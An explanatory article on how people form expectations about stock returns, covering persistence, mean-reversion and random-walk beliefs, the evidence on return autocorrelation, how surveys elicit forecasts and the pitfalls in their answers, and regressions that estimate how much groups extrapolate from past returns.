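# How people form expectations about financial trends: persistence, mean-reversion and random-walk beliefs

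## Continuation, reversal or no pattern: three beliefs about returns

Return expectations are people's forecasts of how much an investment will gain or lose over some future period. Economists care about them because they affect who buys and sells shares, but for a long time economists debated them with hardly any measurements. People differ in how they use recent returns to make these forecasts. If the stock market has risen 20% over the last year, some people will expect another strong year, some will expect the market to lose that gain, and others will think last year's return doesn't help predict next year's.

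Dominitz and Manski (2005), in *Measuring and Interpreting Expectations of Equity Returns*, used survey answers from American adults to sort people into three types whose names are still in use. A persistence type expects recent returns to continue. A mean-reversion type expects the market to reverse them. A random-walk type ignores recent returns and forecasts the long-run average. Finance writers also call persistence types extrapolators and mean-reversion types contrarians.

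### Prices and returns

A return is the percentage change in the value of an investment over a period, which is one year here unless stated otherwise. Ignoring dividends, an index that rises from 100 to 120 has a return of 20%.

The distinction sounds trivial, but a lot of confusion about "trends" comes from sliding between the two. The standard simple model of a stock market is a random walk with drift. Each year the price grows by an average rate m (the drift) plus a chance amount that has nothing to do with earlier years:

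return next year = m + chance

Under this model, nothing pulls the price back to an old level, so a lucky year raises it permanently, and anyone forecasting next year's price needs to know today's. Returns are independent draws around m, so last year's return doesn't help predict the next one. A chart of prices from such a model will show long climbs and slumps that look like trends, while a chart of the returns will look like random noise.

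People who forecast things like sales or exchange rates often use the benchmark "next value equals last value", which they call a random-walk, naive or persistence forecast more or less interchangeably. For the level of a price, this benchmark is close to what the random-walk type believes, minus the drift. But if the values are returns, it becomes "next year's return equals last year's return", which is exactly what the persistence type believes. The same phrase can therefore describe two opposite views of the stock market, so readers of these studies should check whether "value" means a price or a return.

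### Autocorrelation and the best forecast

Between "the past is useless" and "the past repeats itself" there is a continuous scale, and the autocorrelation, written r, measures it. Pair each year's return with the return of the year after, and r is the correlation across all the pairs:

r = covariance(this year's return, next year's return) / variance(returns)

The correlation r runs from -1 to 1. A positive r means that good years tend to be followed by good years, and a negative r means they tend to be followed by bad ones. The square of r is the share of the variation in next year's returns that a straight-line forecast from this year's return can account for, so an r of 0.1 accounts for only 1%.

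The simplest process with a given autocorrelation is the AR(1) process, short for first-order autoregressive. Each value is the mean plus a fixed fraction of the last deviation from the mean, plus chance:

next return = m + r(x - m) + chance

Here x is the last return and m the long-run mean. The fixed fraction and the autocorrelation are the same number, provided it lies strictly between -1 and 1. The best forecast simply drops the chance term:

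best forecast = m + r(x - m)

This forecast is best in the sense that it has the smallest average squared error. For any forecast f, the expected squared error is the variance of the chance term plus the squared gap between f and m + r(x - m). The forecaster can't reduce the variance of the chance term, so the error is smallest when f equals m + r(x - m). If m is 9.5%, r is 0.1 and the last return was 20%, the best forecast is 9.5 + 0.1 × 10.5, or about 10.6%. If r is -0.1, it is about 8.5%. The influence of x fades fast further ahead, because the two-year-ahead forecast uses r squared in place of r.

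### The three types, with numbers

Dominitz and Manski's definitions fit that formula. They set the long-run mean m at 9.5%, from a historical real (after-inflation) return of about 7% plus inflation of 2 to 3%. That is still close to more recent data. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, put the return on US stocks at 9.8% a year before inflation from 1900 to 2025, though this is a compound rate and a plain average of the yearly returns would be somewhat higher.

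The random-walk type forecasts m, the persistence type forecasts x, and the mean-reversion type forecasts 2m - x. These are the best forecasts when r = 0, r = 1 and r = -1, respectively. Suppose an index starts at 100 and then has either a very good or a very bad year.

| Type | Forecast after +20% (index at 120) | Implied index a year later | Forecast after -20% (index at 80) | Implied index a year later |
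|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk | 9.5% | 131.4 | 9.5% | 87.6 |
| Persistence | 20% | 144 | -20% | 64 |
| Mean-reversion | -1% | 118.8 | 39% | 111.2 |

The formula 2m - x gives the return that would make two years average m. After a 20% year, the mean-reversion type expects a return of -1%, which brings the two-year average to 9.5%. An index that started at 100 then ends at 118.8, close to the 119.9 it would have reached by growing 9.5% in both years. The mean-reversion type therefore expects the price to move back towards its old path. This is a stronger claim than saying that an exceptional year will probably be followed by a more ordinary one. The random-walk type accepts the weaker claim too, since it expects 9.5% after a 20% year.

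Dominitz and Manski gave each type a spread as well as a central forecast, because their survey asked for probabilities. All three types expect next year's return to follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The random-walk and mean-reversion types use the long-run standard deviation, 18%, and the persistence type uses the standard deviation of the last five years. The random-walk type therefore sees a 70.1% chance that the market rises. After a year with a 20% return, the mean-reversion type would put that chance at about 48%, and the persistence type would put it at about 87% if the last five years were as volatile as the long run.

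The pure persistence and mean-reversion types are extreme cases, and they don't describe everyone who leans in either direction. If r were 1 or -1 and returns had any element of chance, the spread of yearly returns would grow without limit, which doesn't happen with stocks. A milder type could believe in an r of, say, 0.3. Dominitz and Manski list other variants. A random-walk type could skip the bell curve and count how often the market rose, which was in 10 of the 15 years from 1990 to 2004. A persistence type could look back over some period other than one year. A person could also believe, as in a model by Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, that the market switches between periods of continuation and reversal, and keep revising a guess about which one is under way.

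### How stock returns behave

Which belief fits past returns depends on the time horizon and on whether the returns are for the whole market or for one stock relative to another.

Daily returns are only weakly autocorrelated, and the sign of the correlation has changed over time. For the thirty Dow Jones stocks from 1957 to 1962, Eugene Fama found an average correlation of 0.03 between one day's price change and the next, a figure repeated in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). That correlation explains less than 0.1% of the variation. For the market as a whole, *Autocorrelation of stock and bond returns, 1960–2019* (Lewellen, 2021) found that from 1960 to 1979 a 1% move in a day predicted a further 0.28% in the same direction over the next ten trading days. From 2000 to 2019, the S&P 500 instead tended to reverse about 0.17 percentage points of each 1% move.

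Over months, markets show momentum, meaning that recent winners tend to keep winning for a while. Safari and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Trends and Reversion in Financial Markets on Time Scales from Minutes to Decades*, measured it in 24 futures markets (stock indices, interest rates, currencies and commodities) from 1990 to 2020. They scored the strength of each market's trend as a t-statistic, which measures how far the trend stands out from noise, and regressed the next day's return on that score and its cube. The coefficient was 1.29% of a typical day's swing on the score and -0.62% on the cube. Weak trends therefore tended to continue and strong ones to reverse, with the switch at a score of roughly 1.4, below the level of about 2 at which statisticians usually call a trend significant. The effect was strongest for trends lasting 3 to 12 months, but a single trend score accounted for only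 about 0.013% of the variation in daily returns. The effect has also been fading. Estimates from the same line of research have the persistence term reaching zero somewhere between 2010 and 2030.

Butler, Zawadzki and Butler (2026), in *Idiosyncratic Market Effects in Global Time Series Momentum*, used data on 50 futures markets through June 2026 and found much the same shape. Higher returns over the past 12 months predicted higher later returns across the normal range, which covers more than 95% of observations. After extreme past returns, metals and grains kept trending, while stock indices and currencies reversed, possibly because large funds that hold fixed proportions of each asset sell whatever has risen most. The paper's curves pool all data since 1950, so they don't show whether momentum still works today.

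A second kind of momentum, which people often confuse with the first, compares stocks with each other. Jegadeesh and Titman showed in 1993 that a portfolio formed on the past six months' returns gained an average of 9.5% over the next 12 months (unrelated to the 9.5% mean above), then lost more than half of that over the following 24. Dimson and colleagues put the long-run US reward for this strategy at 7.7% a year, and momentum ranked first in 13 of 24 country-decades in their comparison of investment styles in the US and Britain. The effect is large, but it concerns which stocks to hold, so a person can believe in it and still have no view on whether the index will repeat last year's 20% return.

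There is weak evidence that returns reverse over several years, though people who know the data disagree about it. De Bondt and Thaler reported in 1985 that stocks with poor returns over three to five years went on to beat the previous winners over the next three to five years. For whole markets, Safari and Schmidhuber used monthly prices since 1871 and found that trends of up to a year tended to persist, this persistence vanished at horizons of one to two years, and weak trends over longer horizons tended to reverse. Their long-horizon result pools stocks with bonds, currencies and commodities, and the data were too noisy to establish it for stocks alone.

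Kim, Nelson and Startz (1988), in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices?*, found mean reversion in US stock returns only in 1926-46, the years of the Great Depression and the Second World War. After 1946 returns showed persistence instead. *Mean reversion in the stock market is an 'optical illusion'*, a TKer newsletter article, reprints a conclusion that Dimson, Marsh and Staunton reached in 2013. They tested buying shares when they looked cheap relative to past earnings or dividends, using only information available at the time, and found that this typically lowered returns. They blamed hindsight for the popular impression that markets revert. Their test used valuations, so it bears only indirectly on past returns, but the problem of hindsight applies there too, because investors can't know the long-run mean in advance.

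The random-walk belief fits returns best at the horizon that matters most for surveys, one year to the next. In *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices*, Laudenbach, Weber and colleagues (2023) told half of the retail investors in their experiment that the autocorrelation of aggregate stock returns had historically been close to zero. One would also expect a value near zero at the point where momentum over months gives way to reversal over years.

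However, the US record from 1900 to 2025 is too short to tell whether an autocorrelation close to zero is in fact zero. It has only 126 yearly returns, which gives a standard error of about 0.09, so true values from roughly -0.17 to 0.17 are all hard to rule out. The estimate for five-year returns is much less precise, because 126 years contain only 25 separate five-year stretches.

### Why all three beliefs are reasonable

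Across that range, the best forecast after a 20% year is between 7.7% and 11.3%. The persistence type's forecast of 20% and the mean-reversion type's forecast of -1% are both far outside it, so holding to either makes a forecaster less accurate. Their error is in the size of the adjustment, since the data can't rule out raising or lowering the forecast by a point after a good year.

Each belief also has a plausible rationale. Investors who copy one another can keep a trend going for months. A price that has risen far above what a company or an economy is worth should eventually fall back. And if either pattern were strong and dependable, traders would exploit it until it disappeared, as may have happened to momentum in futures since the 1990s. This is the usual argument for the random walk.

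People may also have different horizons in mind. An investor who expects a trend to continue may be thinking of the next three months, while one who expects a reversal may be thinking of the next five years. Both could be right about the same market on the same day, and they contradict each other only if they give different forecasts for the same period.

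## Asking people what return they expect

A survey question about returns has to name a period, because people with different periods in mind can seem to disagree about the market when they don't. Most surveys ask about the next twelve months. They may ask for a single forecast, the chance of a gain, or the chances of gains and losses of different sizes. The choice of format limits what a researcher can learn about any one person, and it can also change the forecasts people give.

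### Question wordings

The simplest approach is to ask for a single number, called a point forecast. From 1998 to 2002, the bank UBS and the polling firm Gallup asked American households with at least $10,000 in financial assets "what overall rate of return do you think the stock market will provide" over the coming twelve months. Researchers can average the answers or use them directly in a regression. But the answers don't show how sure people are, and a person who answers 10% might mean the average of all the outcomes they can imagine or the most likely one.

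Graham and Harvey's survey fills part of this gap by asking chief financial officers of American companies to forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for the next year and for the next ten years. They also give a return that they think the index has a 1-in-10 chance of beating next year, and another that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below. If a person's beliefs follow a normal distribution, those two returns lie 2.56 standard deviations apart, so answers of 20% and -10% imply a standard deviation of 30/2.56, or about 11.7%.

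Dominitz and Manski, who reprint both of these questionnaires, prefer percent-chance questions, which ask for the probability, from 0 to 100, that a return will exceed some level. In 2002 they placed one on the University of Michigan's Survey of Consumers, a monthly telephone survey of about 500 adults. The interviewer describes a diversified stock fund, asks the respondent to imagine someone investing $1,000 in it tomorrow, and then asks for "the percent chance that this one thousand dollar investment will increase in value" over the year. The question requires no financial vocabulary, and 92% of first-time respondents answered it. But Dominitz and Manski suspect that some people who own funds picture their own fund and report their hopes for it.

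From June 2003 the Michigan interviewers also asked for the chance that the investment would grow by more than prices. The median respondent put this chance 5 points lower than the chance of any gain. The random-walk type would also lower its answer by 5 points, from 70% to 65%, if its mean expected return fell from 9.5% before inflation to 7% after it. Most people therefore seem to have understood the difference between the two questions. The average gap was 9.9 points because a quarter of respondents lowered their answer by 20 points or more.

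Other surveys ask for the chances of passing several thresholds. Dominitz and Manski's own Survey of Economic Expectations (SEE), a national telephone survey, did this between 1999 and 2001. Interviewers first asked for the lowest and highest values that the $1,000 might reach, and used the midpoint to choose four thresholds. Someone whose range centred on $1,150 gave the chances of ending the year with more than $1,000, $1,100, $1,200 and $1,500. Because the thresholds depended on these values, interviewers skipped the percent-chance questions for anyone who couldn't name both. This is part of the reason 27% of respondents didn't estimate the chance of a gain. Among people with no education beyond high school, 48% didn't.

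Hurd, van Rooij and Winter (2010), in *Stock Market Expectations of Dutch Households*, used the same thresholds for everyone. In April 2004 and April 2006 they questioned more than 2,100 members of the CentER panel, a Dutch internet panel. Members imagined putting €10,000 from a rich relative into a fund of large-company shares, then gave the chances of gaining more than 0, 10, 20 and 30% in a year and of losing more than each of these amounts. The RAND American Life Panel, an American internet panel, asked only for the chances of a fund of shares like those in the Dow Jones index gaining value over a year, gaining more than 20%, and losing more than 20%. With only three questions, the panel could repeat them often. *Heterogeneity in households’ stock market beliefs* (von Gaudecker and Wogrolly, 2020) used answers from 3,030 people between 2008 and 2016, with an average of 26 rounds each.

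| Survey | What people state | What a researcher can work out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS/Gallup | One rate of return | The forecast | How sure people are |
| Finance chiefs | One rate of return, plus a high and a low with 1-in-10 odds | The forecast and its spread | The chances in between, without an assumed shape |
| Michigan | The chance that $1,000 grows | Whether a gain seems likelier than a loss | The size of the expected gain |
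| SEE | The chances of passing four amounts chosen for the person | The forecast and its spread, given an assumed shape | The beliefs of the many who couldn't name a lowest and highest value |
| CentER panel | The chances of four gains and four losses | The forecast and its spread, and whether the answers fit together | The beliefs of people whose answers don't fit together |
| RAND panel | The chances of any gain, a gain above 20% and a fall above 20% | A rough forecast | Where in each wide band the person expects the return to fall |

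### Turning percentages into an expected return

Suppose someone sees a 60% chance that the market rises over the next year and a 40% chance that it rises by more than 10%. To get a forecast from these answers, a researcher can assume that the person's beliefs follow a normal distribution. The chance of a return above any level y is then

chance = Φ((mean - y) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Φ equals 60% at z = 0.253 and 40% at z = -0.253, so the two answers give two equations:

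mean - 0 = 0.253 × standard deviation

mean - 10 = -0.253 × standard deviation

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 10 = 0.507 × standard deviation, so the standard deviation is about 19.7%. The mean is 5%.

The first answer alone gives only the first equation, which fixes the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A 60% chance of a gain fits both a mean of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a mean of 7.6% with a standard deviation of 30%. This is the main weakness of the Michigan question, because someone whose answer rises from 60 to 70 may expect a higher return or may just see less risk.

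In the SEE data, a single answer can be a misleading guide to the return people expect. On average, respondents put the chance of a gain at between 66% and 71%, depending on the survey round, almost exactly where the random-walk type puts it. On the Michigan question alone, they would look like people who expect the historical average. But when Dominitz and Manski fitted a normal distribution to each person's four answers, the median mean was 20% and the median standard deviation was 39%, both about twice the historical figures. The chance of a gain under a normal distribution depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so doubling both leaves it at about 70%.

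Three or more answers will rarely lie exactly on one normal curve, so researchers usually use least squares to find the mean and standard deviation that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the stated and fitted chances. Dominitz and Manski did this with four answers per person, and Hurd and colleagues with eight.

The Dutch team also assumed that the logarithm of the growth in price is normal, which is the usual assumption for a random walk in prices. In the worked example, ln(1.1) = 0.0953 replaces 10%, and the fit gives log returns a mean of 4.8% and a standard deviation of 18.8%. This is equivalent to an ordinary expected return of about 6.8%, compared with 5% before. The same two answers can therefore yield forecasts nearly two percentage points apart, so comparisons between studies need to account for which version each one used.

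Researchers can also estimate the expected return without a curve. The thresholds divide the possible returns into bands. The researcher picks one representative return for each band and averages these returns, weighting each by the chance the person gave that band. For the RAND panel, von Gaudecker and Wogrolly used the midpoint of each band and closed off the two outer bands at -32% and 43%, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the Dow's past returns. Here is the calculation for the panel's average answers.

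| Return over the year | Representative return | Average chance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of more than 20% | -26% | 25.4% | -6.60 |
| Fall of up to 20% | -10% | 30.6% | -3.06 |
| Gain of up to 20% | 10% | 17.2% | 1.72 |
| Gain of more than 20% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 8.44 |
| Expected return | | | 0.50 |

An expected return of 0.5% looks very pessimistic next to the Dow's historical 7.3%, mostly because panel members gave large losses a high probability. The random-walk type from the previous section sees a 28% chance of a gain above 20%, close to the panel's average answer, but only a 5% chance of a fall of more than 20%. Panel members put that chance at about 25%. They may have feared a crash, since the data begin in November 2008, or they may have had trouble expressing a small chance as a number.

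The result also depends on the return chosen to represent each band. If people who foresee a gain above 20% have 25% in mind instead of 31.5%, the expected return drops by 1.7 points and turns negative. Narrower bands reduce this problem. Hurd and colleagues compared both methods on each respondent's eight answers, using the average historical return within each band, and found that the results were very close and highly correlated across people.

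### Asking for a price or a return

Experiments have repeatedly found that people's forecasts depend on whether a survey asks for a return or a price, even though anyone who knows today's price can convert one into the other.

Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, collected forecasts for seven stock market series from about 250 students at two German universities. Half the students stated future prices and half stated future returns. Those who stated returns gave higher forecasts for rising series and lower forecasts for falling series than those who stated prices, so asking for returns made people look more like they expected trends to persist. Their ranges also implied less volatility, which made them look more confident. Both effects were weaker among students with more financial education.

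A later paper, *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets* (Glaser, Iliewa and Weber, 2016; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2019), found a different pattern in three studies. In the first, 179 people recruited through a university laboratory in Mannheim saw one year of monthly data for each of ten invented assets. Some saw prices as a line and others saw returns as bars, and within each group some forecast next month's price and others next month's return. Everyone was paid the same. The second study had 169 participants, twenty assets and higher pay for accurate forecasts. In the third, 212 German finance professionals forecast the DAX, Germany's main share index, one month ahead in up to 12 rounds between 2012 and 2015, using whatever information they liked.

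In all three studies, people asked to forecast returns were more optimistic than people asked to forecast prices. The gap was 2.4 percentage points a month in the first study, 1.9 in the second and 1.1 among the professionals. In both laboratory studies, a computer drew the invented assets' returns from distributions with a mean of either 1.4% or -1.4% a month, so the wording of the question moved forecasts by more than the size of the true mean. For forecasts a year ahead, the professionals' gap was 1.8 points, though that estimate is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.079).

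People who saw returns as bars also gave lower forecasts than people who saw prices as a line, by 1.7 points in the first study and about 1 point in the second. Most of the distortion came from people who saw prices and had to forecast returns, or the reverse, so a survey that shows a chart should ask about whichever of the two the chart shows. Participants who did better on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers were less affected by both the question and the chart. Professional experience did not remove the effect of the question.

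The disagreement between the two papers matters for measuring expectation types. If asking for returns exaggerates both rises and falls, as in the 2005 paper, a survey that asks for returns will find more extrapolation than one that asks for prices. If it raises all forecasts by a similar amount, the average will be too high but the difference between forecasts after good and bad years will stay the same. The 2016 paper found no significant difference in its effect between positive and negative past performance. Its comparison is cleaner because it used invented assets and the same data frequency in both kinds of chart. The earlier work used real series, some with their real names, so students may have brought in outside knowledge.

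Average forecasts from surveys with different formats aren't comparable. The Gallup and finance-chief surveys ask for a rate of return. The Michigan, SEE and CentER questions have people think about what a sum of money will be worth, and the Philadelphia Fed's Livingston Survey asks for index levels. The experiments all asked for point forecasts, so the size of the effect on percent-chance answers is unknown.

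### Rounded answers

People rarely give a chance of 63%. Dominitz and Manski found that outside the extremes, where answers such as 1 or 98 do occur, people round to the nearest 5 or 10, and more coarsely around 50. Their remedy is to treat each answer as a range:

| Answer | Range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 |
| 100 | 95 to 100 |
| 50 | 40 to 60 |
| Other multiples of 10 | 5 points either way |
| Numbers ending in 5 | 3 points either way |
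| Any other number | 1 point either way |

These widths are judgments, since nobody observes how much a particular person rounds, but they show how precise a fitted forecast is. In the worked example, the answer of 60 could stand for anything from 55 to 65, and 40 for anything from 35 to 45. Across those ranges, the fitted mean runs from about 2.5% to 7.5% and the standard deviation from 13% to 40%. Reporting this person's expected return as 5.0% suggests far more precision than two round numbers can support.

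Asking about more thresholds helps, because errors in eight answers will partly cancel, but it makes the questionnaire longer. Many researchers, including Hurd and colleagues, take the answers as they stand. *Dynamics and heterogeneity of subjective stock market expectations* (Heiss, Hurd and colleagues, 2019) instead builds rounding into its statistical model of such answers. Ignoring the rounding probably does little harm to averages over thousands of people, but it is riskier when a study assigns each person to a type from one or two answers.

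### When 50% means "don't know"

In 2000 Bruine de Bruin and colleagues suggested that some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, rather than to state a probability. If returns are normally distributed, a 50% chance of a gain implies an expected return of zero, whatever the spread. A researcher who takes every 50 literally therefore counts people with no view as forecasting a flat market. People who always answer 50 for lack of a view also make the group's average answer respond less to past returns than the average among everyone else.

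Estimates differ on how many people say 50% when they mean "don't know". Dominitz and Manski used the Michigan respondents who answered twice, six months apart. About 23% of them said 50% the first time and 22% the second time, but only 7% said it both times. Dominitz and Manski reasoned that someone who uses 50% to mean "don't know" would do so in both interviews, so such people make up no more than a third of those who say 50%. In the RAND panel, members who gave a 50% chance of a gain were then asked directly whether they thought a rise and a fall equally likely or were just unsure. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly report that in 53% of cases they were unsure.

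The RAND figure is better evidence because the Michigan bound holds only if not knowing is permanent, and someone who said 50 in June for lack of a view might easily have said 40 in December. But 53% could still be somewhat high, since a choice between two options may lead people who are only a little unsure to pick "unsure". Experience with surveys also seems to matter. Hurd and colleagues found fewer answers of 50 in the CentER panel than in many other surveys, and attributed this to its members' long practice with such questions.

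Asking the follow-up question lets researchers analyse the unsure group separately, which is better than dropping it because these people also own and trade shares. For older data with no follow-up, it's worth running the analysis with and without the answers of 50 and reporting whether the conclusion changes.

### Impossible answers

People can also contradict themselves when they answer percent-chance questions. A 30% chance that the market rises and a 40% chance that it rises by more than 20% can't both be right, since every rise of more than 20% is also a rise. In the RAND panel, about 40% of sets of three answers contained such a contradiction, and von Gaudecker and Wogrolly give a similar figure for the Dutch data.

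In their fitted estimates, Hurd and colleagues left out anyone whose stated chances rose as the gains or losses got bigger, and anyone whose chances of a gain and of a loss added up to more than 100%. This makes the curve-fitting possible but changes who is in the sample, because share owners in their data were more likely to give valid answers. In the RAND panel, people with more financial knowledge contradicted themselves less and were more optimistic, so excluding contradictory answers would make the public look better informed and more optimistic than it is.

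Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly kept every respondent. When two answers conflicted, they left the answer about any gain unchanged and moved the other just far enough to remove the contradiction. In the example above, this lowers the chance of a gain over 20% from 40% to 30%, which leaves no chance of a gain between 0 and 20%. If the same person also reports a 20% chance of a loss of more than 20%, the band method gives an expected return of -0.75%.

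The person may instead have understood the second question as "if the market rises, how likely is it to rise by more than 20%?" In that case the overall chance of such a gain is 40% of 30%, or 12%, and the expected return is -4.6%. The expected returns under the two readings differ by almost 4 points, which is large given that the standard deviation of average expected returns across the panel's members was 5.8 points. Repeating an analysis with only the answer about any gain, as von Gaudecker and Wogrolly did, avoids the contradiction. An online questionnaire could also point it out immediately and let the person correct it.

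### Whether people have an expectation at all

These remedies assume that people have an expectation and report it badly. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* by asking people for a forecast and then immediately asking whether they already had an expectation before the survey. People could say that they had a fairly precise one, that they had a rough one, or that "I formed my expectation only during today’s survey". Either of the first two answers counted as having an expectation.

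In their main survey, of 3,017 US households in July 2025, only 41% had an expectation about stock market returns, compared with 60% for inflation and 30% for the US central bank's interest rate. The share with an expectation about stock returns was higher among people with money at stake, at 57% of shareholders and 67% of people who had recently traded shares.

People may not remember accurately whether they had a view, so the researchers checked the measure in several ways. Respondents said they had a prior expectation 97% of the time on matters such as whether their own life will end, and 8% of the time on matters such as who will win Malaysia's football league. In another test, with 1,980 people, the researchers had some participants answer questions and read up on stock returns, then asked everyone about prior expectations a day later. The preparation raised the share with an expectation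 about returns by about 25 percentage points, from 46% in the control group. If the measure is still biased, it is probably too high, since people like to seem informed.

People without a prior expectation are more influenced by an example number in the survey when they give a forecast. In September 2025 the researchers briefly explained to 2,953 UK households what a return is, then asked them to forecast the next year's stock return. The explanation used a 2% return as its example for a random half and a 20% return for the other half. The average forecast was 5.5% with the low example and 4.1 points higher with the high one. The difference was 4.9 points among people without a prior expectation and 2.6 points among those with one. A further experiment found the same pattern even though the researchers told participants that the example number was random and wasn't a forecast.

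This is a serious problem for measuring the level of people's expectations, because an arbitrary example moved the average by about as much as the gap between "pessimistic" and "in line with history" in many surveys. Surveys with thresholds may face a similar problem, since a question about a 20% gain also puts the number 20 in people's heads. It is sensible to leave example numbers out of the introduction and to keep the thresholds the same in every round, so that any influence the thresholds have stays constant.

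People without a prior expectation also relied less on their forecasts. The UK participants then divided a hypothetical £10,000 between a share fund and a savings bond paying 3%. For each extra percentage point of return they expected, people with a prior expectation put 1.38 percentage points more into shares, and people without one put in 0.75 points more. Both figures are far below the 4 to 6 points that a standard portfolio model predicts.

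One good argument for survey data is that people can have a habit of thought without having a number ready. An expectation type is a way of turning past returns into a forecast, and someone who hasn't thought about the market for months may still reason "it did well last year, so it will probably do well again" when an interviewer calls. A survey can pick up that habit even if the forecast is new. Researchers can also ask people directly what pattern they think past returns show, as Laudenbach and colleagues did. The anchoring experiment weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because it shows that an on-the-spot forecast combines the habit with whatever else is on the person's mind.

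Another argument is that the answers predict behaviour. In the CentER panel, Hurd and colleagues found that someone with a 10-point higher expected return was 2.9 points more likely to own shares in 2004 and 4.9 points more likely in 2006, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. Only about 15% of the sample owned shares, so these are large differences. People who bought their first shares between the two surveys also raised their estimated chance of a gain the most, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Hurd and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run the other way, with people buying shares for some other reason and then persuading themselves that returns will be good.

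The UK experiment gives some evidence on causation because each person saw a randomly chosen example. Among people without a prior expectation, those who saw the 20% example put 6.0 percentage points more of the £10,000 into shares. Their new forecasts may have guided their choices, but the example could also have made shares look attractive without changing any forecast. People with a prior expectation raised their forecasts by 2.6 points but hardly changed their investments.

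Andre and colleagues argue that a large minority of households do have a view about returns, and that studying it remains essential. They point out that their question about prior expectations is simple to add to any survey and helps identify the people who had none. A researcher who adds it can check whether a finding, such as higher forecasts after a good year, also holds among people who had a forecast before the survey.

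## Estimating how much a group extrapolates

To tell whether a group extrapolates, researchers check over many survey rounds whether its average forecast rises after good years and falls after bad ones. A single round isn't enough because it records only one average forecast after one run of past returns. Researchers measure the effect with the extrapolation coefficient, b, the number of points by which a forecast rises when last year's return is one point higher. It is 1 for the persistence type, 0 for the random-walk type and -1 for the mean-reversion type. A real group's coefficient falls somewhere in between.

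### A regression with fading weights

The quickest way to estimate b is to regress the average forecast on the market's return over the past twelve months:

average forecast = a + b × last year's return + error

This treats a return from eleven months ago exactly like one from last month, and ignores everything older than a year. The standard procedure instead gives each past return a weight that shrinks with age:

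average forecast = a + c × (w0 R0 + w1 R1 + w2 R2 + ...) + error

wj = λ^j / (1 + λ + λ² + ...)

R0 is the latest return, R1 the one before it, and so on. The weights add up to 1, so the bracket is a weighted average of past returns. When that average rises by one point, the forecast rises by c points. The fading rate λ lies between 0 and 1. Only the latest return counts when λ is near 0, and old returns count almost as much as new ones when it is near 1.

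Suppose the market returned 20% last year, 5% the year before and -10% the year before that.

| Year | Return | Weight if λ = 0.5 | Product | Weight if λ = 0.9 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20% | 0.571 | 11.43 | 0.369 | 7.38 |
| Two years ago | 5% | 0.286 | 1.43 | 0.332 | 1.66 |
| Three years ago | -10% | 0.143 | -1.43 | 0.299 | -2.99 |
| Weighted average | | | 11.43 | | 6.05 |

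If a is 8.55 and c is 0.1, a group forecasts 9.5% whenever the weighted average is 9.5%. After these three years, a group with a λ of 0.5 forecasts 9.7%, and one with a λ of 0.9 forecasts 9.2%. The second group's forecast is below 9.5% even after a 20% year because the group still gives a lot of weight to the bad year. If last year's return had been one percentage point higher, the forecast would be higher by c × w0, which is 0.057 points for the first group and 0.037 for the second. With yearly data, b equals c × w0.

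To estimate the formula, a researcher picks a value of λ, computes the weighted average for each survey date using only returns that people could have known by then, and runs an ordinary regression. The researcher repeats this for many values of λ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Statistical software can automate this search, which is called nonlinear least squares.

Twelve-month returns from two consecutive months share eleven months of data, so a hundred monthly rounds contain far less information than a hundred independent observations. Ordinary standard errors don't account for this overlap and make the result look too certain. Researchers usually replace them with Newey-West standard errors, which allow for errors that are correlated from month to month.

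λ also can't be interpreted without its time unit. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (2024) fitted the same kind of model to contests in which people ranked ten stocks and found a λ of 0.28 a week, so a return lost nearly all its influence within a month. The estimate also depends on how many past returns the formula includes. For rankings that ChatGPT produced, λ was 0.07 with 12 weekly returns and 0.27 with 24.

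The formula is also linear, so it can't represent people who react more to losses than to gains, or whose forecasts stop rising once returns become extreme. *Asymmetric Nonlinear Return Extrapolation and Optimal Portfolio Choice under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) points out this limitation in the theoretical literature.

### Six surveys from 1963 to 2011

Greenwood and Shleifer's *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), the best-known application, combines six American sources. Three of them, Gallup, the American Association of Individual Investors and Investors Intelligence (which classifies the forecasts of more than 120 investment newsletters), sort opinions into optimistic, neutral and pessimistic. For these, Greenwood and Shleifer subtracted the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists. Robert Shiller's survey of wealthy individuals gives the percentage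 who expect the market to rise. Only Graham and Harvey's survey of chief financial officers and a set of Michigan surveys, which asked about the next two to three years, recorded expected returns in percent.

| Survey | Period | Rounds | Variation explained by last year's return | λ per quarter | Correlation with dividend-price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 1996–2011 | 135 | 61% | 0.77 | -0.33 |
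| Finance chiefs | 2000–2011 | 42 | 13% | 0.46 | -0.44 |
| Individual Investors | 1987–2011 | 294 | 14% | 0.39 | -0.31 |
| Newsletters | 1963–2011 | 588 | 19% | 0.49 | -0.19 |
| Shiller | 1999–2011 | 132 | 0.2% | 0.33 | -0.55 |
| Michigan | 2000–2005 | 22 | 19% | 0.92 | -0.57 |

Forecasts rose with last year's return in all six surveys, and the link was statistically significant in the first four. In Shiller's survey there was almost no link, and its λ is too imprecise to interpret. The Michigan result is based on only 22 rounds. When Greenwood and Shleifer added the price-dividend ratio, a measure of how expensive shares are, forecasts in every survey, including Shiller's, were higher when shares were expensive.

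The average λ, which also counts a combined index of three of the surveys, was 0.56 per quarter. A return from four quarters earlier therefore has 0.56 to the fourth power, or about 10%, of the weight of the latest one. (The note under Greenwood and Shleifer's table of estimates has the meaning of λ backwards, so readers should go by the formula.)

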